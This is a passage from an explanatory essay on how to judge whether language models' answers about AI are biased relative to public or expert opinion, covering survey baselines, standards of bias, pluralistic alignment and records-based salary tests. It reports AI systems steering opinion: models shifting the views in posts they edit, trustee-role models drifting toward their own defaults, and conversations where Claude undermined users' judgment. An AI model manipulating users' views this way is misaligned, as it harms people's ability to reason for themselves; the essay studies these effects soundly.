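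The deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on average, but the conversations with chatbots did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with users more readily than citizens with other political views would, but they did not test this. The six models differed little in their influence.

*DeliberationBench* measures how a model changes its users' opinions, so it can't show how far the model's own answers are from the public's. A model could give users balanced information, and so change their opinions much as deliberation would, but still give one-sided answers to a poll. But the experiment shows a problem with using a model's users as the reference population. If conversations change people's views, a model could draw its users towards its own position and then appear to represent them.

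Researchers could still use the same polls as a baseline for a model's own answers. They could put the 36 chatbot proposals to the model and compare its responses with the participants' views before and after deliberation. For example, if participants' support for a proposal rose from 40% to 55% and the model supported it on 60% of runs, the model would be 20 points from their views before deliberation and 5 points from their views after it. However, the participants deliberated in 2023, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that such results may become outdated quickly on a subject like AI.

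### Conditions for a fair match

Whichever group a researcher chooses, the model and the people should get the same question with the same answer options. O'Donovan and colleagues' figures on training data show how much the options can matter. Among the British public, 37% wanted companies to need explicit permission, a lower share than among researchers. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Leaving out those answers raises the public's share to 49%, compared with 49% for academic researchers and 45% for those in industry, so the apparent difference mostly disappears.

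Researchers also have to report the exact question they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert answered 80%, but this is a forecast of what the panel will believe, which may differ from the probability that such a system will exist. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* objected to an error in this kind of framing, and the institute revised the text.

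The model and the survey respondents should also answer in the same language. They did not in the study that compared models' English answers with Serbian volunteers' answers. Pew conducted its American survey in both English and Spanish, so a model polled only in English does not match it exactly.

The date of a survey matters most when opinion is changing. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of local officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%. A model that stayed at 40% on the same question would have been 3 points above the officials in 2022 and 18 points above them in 2023. Which date to use for the model is less obvious. A model polled in December 2026 may have learned mostly from text written a year or more earlier, so it makes sense to report how far its answers are from polls taken at both times.

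Anyone who works from a survey's raw data should apply the pollster's weights. Pew included extra Asian adults in its 2024 sample to report their views more precisely. In that survey, 31% of Asian adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public as a whole. Counting every respondent equally would make the public look more hopeful than it is.

The comparison should include subgroups and the full range of answers as well as the total. Among American adults, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect, and the gap between the sexes was even larger among experts. Similar totals can also hide different opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Pew's experts chose "equally concerned and excited"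 as often as the public did, but many of the experts may have meant that they felt strongly both ways, and many of the public that they felt mildly both ways.

### Why one averaged target doesn't help

Averaging the public and expert figures doesn't settle the choice between them, because the midpoint represents neither group. The midpoint of 17% and 56% is 36.5%, which would make the model at 40% look almost perfectly balanced, but even a model that matched the midpoint exactly would be 19.5 points away from each group.

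The average also depends on how much each group counts. Pooling all of Pew's respondents would give a target of about 23%, because the survey included over five times as many members of the public as experts. Weighting the groups by their real numbers would bring it back to about 17%, since AI experts are a tiny part of the population. By setting the weights, the researcher would still be choosing between the public and the experts, but less openly.

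Separate baselines for experts and the public can show differences that an average can't, especially across several questions. Pew asked both groups whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in particular occupations. Experts were more likely than the public to expect losses for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%), but less likely to expect them for teachers (31% against 43%). A model that follows expert opinion should show the same pattern, while one that simply speaks well of AI would probably predict few losses in all three occupations. Both models could give the same hopeful answer to a general question about AI's effects.

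Reporting several baselines also makes it harder to pick a convenient one. A researcher who had already seen the results could choose among the seven groups in the first table to present the same model as much more hopeful than people, much less hopeful, or about average. Researchers can guard against this by naming the reference populations before polling the model and reporting its gap from each.

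## When is a gap from the public a bias?

A gap between a model and the public is evidence of bias only if the model should have answered as the public did. For many questions about AI, there is no good reason to think it should have. For some, such as what AI jobs pay, a model that matched the public might only be repeating the public's mistakes.

Anyone who moves from a gap to a charge of bias relies on three premises:

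1. The model's answers differ from the public's.
2. The difference is real, and not an artefact of the prompt or of how the researcher counted refusals.
3. The public's response distribution is the right standard for the model's answers.

A model is biased if its answers differ from the public's, the difference is real, and the public's answers are the right standard. Researchers can measure the difference and vary the prompt to check that it is real. But no poll can show that the public's answers are the right standard, because that is a claim about how a model should answer. This premise is easy to overlook when a table lists the public's answers beside the model's, because the layout suggests that the public's answers are the correct ones.

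### What "bias" adds to "gap"

Philosophers disagree about whether calling something a bias is always a criticism. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) compares two accounts. On the functional account, which Johnson helped to develop, it isn't always a criticism, because a bias is whatever tips a system towards one conclusion when the evidence fits several. The human visual system, for example, assumes that light comes from above, which helps it tell bumps from hollows. Nearly every model that takes a position on AI has a bias in this uncritical sense, because the evidence alone doesn't settle whether to be more excited or more concerned.

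The philosopher Thomas Kelly's norm-theoretic account defines a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. People who accuse a model of bias usually mean something like this, so their accusation is incomplete until they name the standard.

Even a systematic error may not be a bias in the ordinary sense, according to *Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer imagines a basketball referee who always gets the same rule wrong, but does so equally often for both teams, and so is incompetent without favouring either. Similarly, a model that overestimated every salary by 8% would give figures for AI jobs that were too high without favouring AI. To show favouritism, a researcher has to compare how the model treats AI with how it treats something relevantly similar.

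The reviewer also denies that people are biased when they follow misleading evidence, as they did when they believed that the sun goes around the earth. Similarly, a model trained on text that exaggerates AI's benefits might only be reflecting its evidence. That could affect how much anyone blames the model or its developer, but users would still get exaggerated answers.

### Whether the question has a right answer

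What AI jobs pay is a factual question. If people guessed $90,000 on average and payroll records showed $130,000, a model that answered $130,000 would be correct, even though its answer was $40,000 above the public's average guess.

Factual questions are harder to answer when their terms are vague. For instance, no sharp line separates AI jobs from ordinary software jobs. In their study of salary estimates, Trabelsi and colleagues had a language model score job titles from 0 to 100 for how specific they were to AI. They counted titles scoring 70 or more as AI jobs and those scoring 30 or less as other jobs, and left out the rest. A human expert agreed with 95% of the labels in a sample. The jobs left out might pay differently, so another reasonable definition of an AI job could give a different correct answer.

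Most Americans expect AI to cut employment. This is a prediction, so no one can tell yet whether they or a model that disagrees with them is right. Meanwhile, researchers can check the model's forecasts on questions whose outcomes are already known. If those forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gave a 70% chance will have happened.

Some predictions will be hard to score even after their target date. If employment has fallen by 2046, the cause could be a recession or an ageing population, so economists would have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to do it if humanity died out, and humanity's survival wouldn't refute a model that put the risk at 10%.

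Pew's item on excitement and concern is evaluative, and no record could show that someone was wrong to be more excited than concerned. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes "correct" answers from "reasonable" ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

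None of Pew's three answers is correct in this sense. "More concerned" (52%) and "equally concerned and excited" (37%) are clearly reasonable. Only 9% chose "more excited", but that is still more than 20 million American adults. If all three are reasonable, a model can give any of them without making a mistake, however much its answers differ from the public's.

Answers to evaluative questions are hard to judge when they rest on a false belief. If a model says it is more excited because AI has already cured a particular disease, and AI hasn't, the reason is an error even though the excitement isn't. Researchers can catch such errors only if they ask for reasons as well as a choice. Popular support can't settle whether the answer is mistaken, because by Sorensen and colleagues' definition a false belief could count as reasonable if enough people held it.

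### Four standards for a model's answers

If the public isn't automatically the standard, researchers have to choose one. The table applies four possible standards to a hypothetical model that usually answers "more excited than concerned".

| Standard | What counts as bias | Verdict on the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | False claims, or forecasts that tend to miss in one direction | None, unless its reasons are false |
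| Mirroring | Answers in different proportions from a chosen population's | Biased, because only 9% of Americans give that answer |
| Neutrality | Favouring one side where reasonable people disagree | Biased, as a model that was usually "more concerned" would be |
| Considered interests | Answers that work against what users would want if they were well informed and had time to think | Depends on what users do because of the answer |

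Accuracy is the least controversial of these standards, but it applies only where an answer can be true or false.

Mirroring is the standard behind the argument from gap to bias. Sorensen and colleagues call a model that meets it distributionally pluralistic. For every question $x$ and answer $y$,

$$P_M(y \mid x) \approx P_H(y \mid x)$$

where $P_M$ is the share of the model's responses that give the answer and $P_H$ is the share of people who do. This is clearly the right goal for a model that simulates survey respondents. It is a strange one for a chatbot advising individuals. If 100 people asked it about AI, about 52 would hear that concern should outweigh excitement and 9 would hear the opposite, depending only on chance. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that it isn't clear which population a general chatbot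 should match.

They also describe two other ways for a model to respect disagreement. An "Overton pluralistic" model sets out all the reasonable answers, and a "steerably pluralistic" model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request. A model could do both well and still have a large gap from the public when a researcher makes it pick one option. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore treats these as different goals that need different evidence. It also separates the choice of goal from the choice of people whose judgments define success.

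Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral, so aiming for neutrality may not avoid the problem of choosing a population. A moderate view is also a political position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. On Pew's item, for example, "equally concerned and excited" is itself an opinion, held by 37% of Americans.

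Fisher and colleagues still think that developers should try to get closer to neutrality, and they describe eight ways of doing so, including refusing to answer, presenting every reasonable view, and giving the same answer whoever is asking. All of these involve trade-offs. Refusing can keep useful information from people, and presenting opposing views as equals can make a weak one look as credible as a strong one. If good evidence emerged that AI was reducing employment, a model that gave equal space to both sides would look neutral but misinform people.

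The US government uses two of the four standards when it buys language models. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directs federal agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in their contracts. Neither principle requires a model to match public opinion. It's unclear from the memo whether a lean towards AI would violate the neutrality principle, since enthusiasm for a technology isn't obviously an ideology.

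### Delegates, trustees and people's considered interests

Political theorists have long debated a similar choice for elected representatives. A delegate votes as constituents would, while a trustee votes for what seems best for those constituents. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when language models take on these two roles.

The researchers used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 fictional American voters, then had four models vote on policies on the voters' behalf. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be in the short and long run if a policy passed or failed, and a formula turned these estimates into a vote. Some policies were contested, such as raising immigration, while others concerned topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination. They also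 recorded each model's default, the vote it gave when the prompt described no voter.

When the trustees gave most weight to the long run, their votes on contested policies agreed more often with the model's own default. Agreement rose from 57% as a delegate to 72% as a trustee for Claude Sonnet, and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average across the four models. Agreement with the default rose most among the fictional Republicans, from 19% to nearly 62%, and fell slightly among the Democrats, from 92% to 86%.

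The trustees did better on topics where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off, since trustees can move votes toward expert knowledge but also toward the model's own leanings.

The case for trustees is weaker than this suggests. On the topics with expert agreement, every model's default already matched the experts, so the improvement could come from the same drift towards the default rather than from better judgment. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test topics on which a model's default is wrong. And because the voters were fictional, the study can't show whether either kind of vote would have served real people.

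None of the 15 policies in the main results was about AI, but the same problem would arise for AI policies. A model that favors AI will probably judge that more AI is good for its users, and a researcher who used that judgment as the standard would find no bias. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises a related concern about developers. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality "at a very broad level".

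Researchers can learn about people's considered interests without relying on a model's or developer's judgment. They can use deliberative polls, or ask users again after they have acted on a model's advice. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* studied conversations in which Claude may have undermined users' own judgment. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably at the time, but poorly once they appeared to have acted on them. Immediate approval would therefore be a poor measure of whether a model's advice about an AI career had served someone well.

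### Whether a widely used model should leave public opinion alone

The best argument for mirroring is the scale of a model's influence. A teacher who is enthusiastic about AI might influence a few classes, but a model that gives equally enthusiastic answers reaches many millions of people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns that nudging people towards the model's own views could have "an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. If a model's answers were spread like the public's, its influence would have no overall direction, and people would decide for themselves what to think about AI.

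There is good evidence that conversations with models can change opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with models. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of its immediate effect remained a month later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports lasting changes, mostly without people being aware of them. But both studies used chatbots set up to push people in a particular direction, so the results don't show how much a model's ordinary lean would matter.

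Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They instructed models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving the original voice and meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions expressed. One Gemma model made posts more favourable towards every topic except atheism, and made posts about atheism less favourable.

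They then modelled a social network in which an AI edits everything people write. An opinion $x$, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), reaches readers as $mx+(1-m)\nu$. Here $\nu$ is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and $m$ is the weight that the original opinion keeps. People repeatedly update their opinions by averaging what they read with the opinion they started with, which gets a weight of $\lambda$. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the average opinion moves from $\bar{x}_0$ to

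$$\bar{x}^{*}=\frac{\lambda\bar{x}_0+(1-\lambda)(1-m)\nu}{1-(1-\lambda)m}$$

In an invented example, the public's average opinion of AI is 0.40, the AI has $\nu = 0.70$ and $m = 0.9$, and people have $\lambda = 0.2$. One round of editing shifts the average post from 0.40 to 0.43. Readers' opinions then become more favourable, and so do the posts they write, which the AI edits again. The average opinion eventually settles at about 0.49, a shift nearly three times the size of the first.

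The formula also gives a precise version of the argument for mirroring. If $\nu$ equals the public's starting average, the average never moves.

One reply is that keeping the average fixed doesn't preserve the range of opinion. With $\nu$ at the average, every edited post looks closer to the average than its author intended, so unusual views become harder to see. A model that drew its answers at random from the public's distribution would avoid this, but its advice to each person would depend on chance.

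Another reason not to mirror public opinion is that it sometimes ought to change. If a widely used model had mirrored the views in Pew's 2022 poll, it would have held back the rise in concern that followed, even if people had good reasons for that concern. The argument for mirroring is even weaker on factual questions, because part of an adviser's job is to correct people's mistakes.

Even if a model's poll answers match the public's, its influence may not be neutral. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the opinions models stated directly and the shifts they introduced when editing people's posts, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in those shifts. For example, the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to make people's posts less favourable to it.

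Developers can also try to limit a model's influence without copying the public. Anthropic's constitution favours balanced information and helping people to reason for themselves, but it describes giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as dishonest. Balance can affect opinion too. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after people had used language models extensively. The paper favours models that adapt to each user, but acknowledges that this could trap people in filter bubbles, where they mostly meet views they already hold.

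The argument from scale is therefore a good reason to measure gaps, and for a model to be careful about volunteering opinions on AI. But the argument is about influence, and it doesn't show that a model's answers to Pew's item should be split 9%, 37% and 52%.

### Comparing models with official records

Trabelsi and colleagues compared models with official records, which avoided the question of whether the public is the right standard. In the revised 2026 version of their study, they gave eleven models three tasks and used the word "bias" only where they had such a record.

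In the first task, the researchers used 100 prompts to ask models for the five best investments, subjects to study, careers or startup ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists. Nearly all the lists of subjects and startups included it, compared with 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists. The researchers call this prominence, not bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such a list. AI may be one of the best subjects to study, for example. They also note that asking for the "top" options "right now", as their prompts did, makes models more likely to recommend AI.

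Salaries provide a better test because estimates can be checked against records. The researchers took 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs from US Department of Labor files, matched by year, occupation, state, industry, full-time status and wage level. The models overestimated pay for both groups, by an average of 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points.

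Across 495 pairs of these jobs, replacing only the job title with the AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%. The AI jobs in these pairs did pay more according to the records, but only by 2.7%, so the title raised the estimates to about 7.3% above what the recorded difference justifies.

These records are an imperfect answer key because they give the "prevailing wage", a standard rate for a given job and area, which can differ from what an employer pays. If AI jobs tend to pay further above that rate than other jobs do, part of the apparent error could be accurate knowledge of actual pay.

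The third task doesn't have this problem, because it used counts of degrees and other credentials that colleges had awarded. The models overestimated the figures for AI programmes by 28% relative to similar computing programmes. But about a third of the yearly records showed no credentials, and a model could easily overestimate a programme that had hardly begun. When the researchers kept only programmes with a record from the previous year, the excess fell to about 15% and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

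Despite these weaknesses, all eleven models leaned towards AI on both salaries and credentials. This is better evidence of bias than any survey gap, because the standard doesn't depend on whom the researcher polled. The questions also don't ask for an opinion, so a model should be less likely to respond that it has none.

The study can't show what attitude the models express towards AI, though. A model could overestimate AI salaries and still answer "more concerned than excited", just as a person can think that AI jobs pay extremely well and that AI is bad for the world. The models may only have learned to associate AI job titles with large numbers. The study also swapped whole titles, so words other than "AI" may have contributed to the overestimates. Surveying the same eleven models would show whether those that overestimate AI salaries most also express the most favourable attitudes towards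 AI.

### How a model can match the public and still be biased

If people overestimate AI salaries as much as models do, a model's estimates could match the public's and still be too high. By the mirroring standard, this model would have no bias, but its figures would mislead anyone who used them to choose a career.

A match can also come from errors that cancel out across questions, for example when a model is too pessimistic about medical care and equally too optimistic about elections.

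A model can also match the public overall while misrepresenting groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that reversed these figures would match the overall 50% but be 60 points off for each group.

### Evidence that would turn a gap into a finding of bias

Researchers who suspect bias should name their standard before they see the answers and explain why it suits the question. What they need after that depends on the kind of claim:

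- For a factual question, they need records showing that the model's errors lean one way, and that they lean further for AI than for closely matched subjects.
- For a prediction, they need many forecasts that events have since settled, with misses mostly in one direction. A single miss is weak evidence, because an event with a 30% chance should happen 30% of the time.
- For an evaluative question, they need signs of unequal treatment. For example, a model might readily argue that AI does more good than harm but refuse to argue the reverse, or it might present a disputed view of AI as settled fact.
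- For a claim about people's interests, they need to assign people at random to different advice and ask them later, once they have acted on it, how it turned out.

In each case, the result should hold across different wordings, and control topics should show whether it is particular to AI.

A finding of bias wouldn't show that the developer intended it. Intent matters for US government contracts, because the Office of Management and Budget's memo says developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs. A lean that came from the training text by accident may not violate this rule. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it would help locate the cause. If the lean appears only in the assistant, the developer's later training probably produced it. But only evidence about the developer's decisions, such as internal documents or instructions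 to the people who rated answers, could show that the lean was deliberate.
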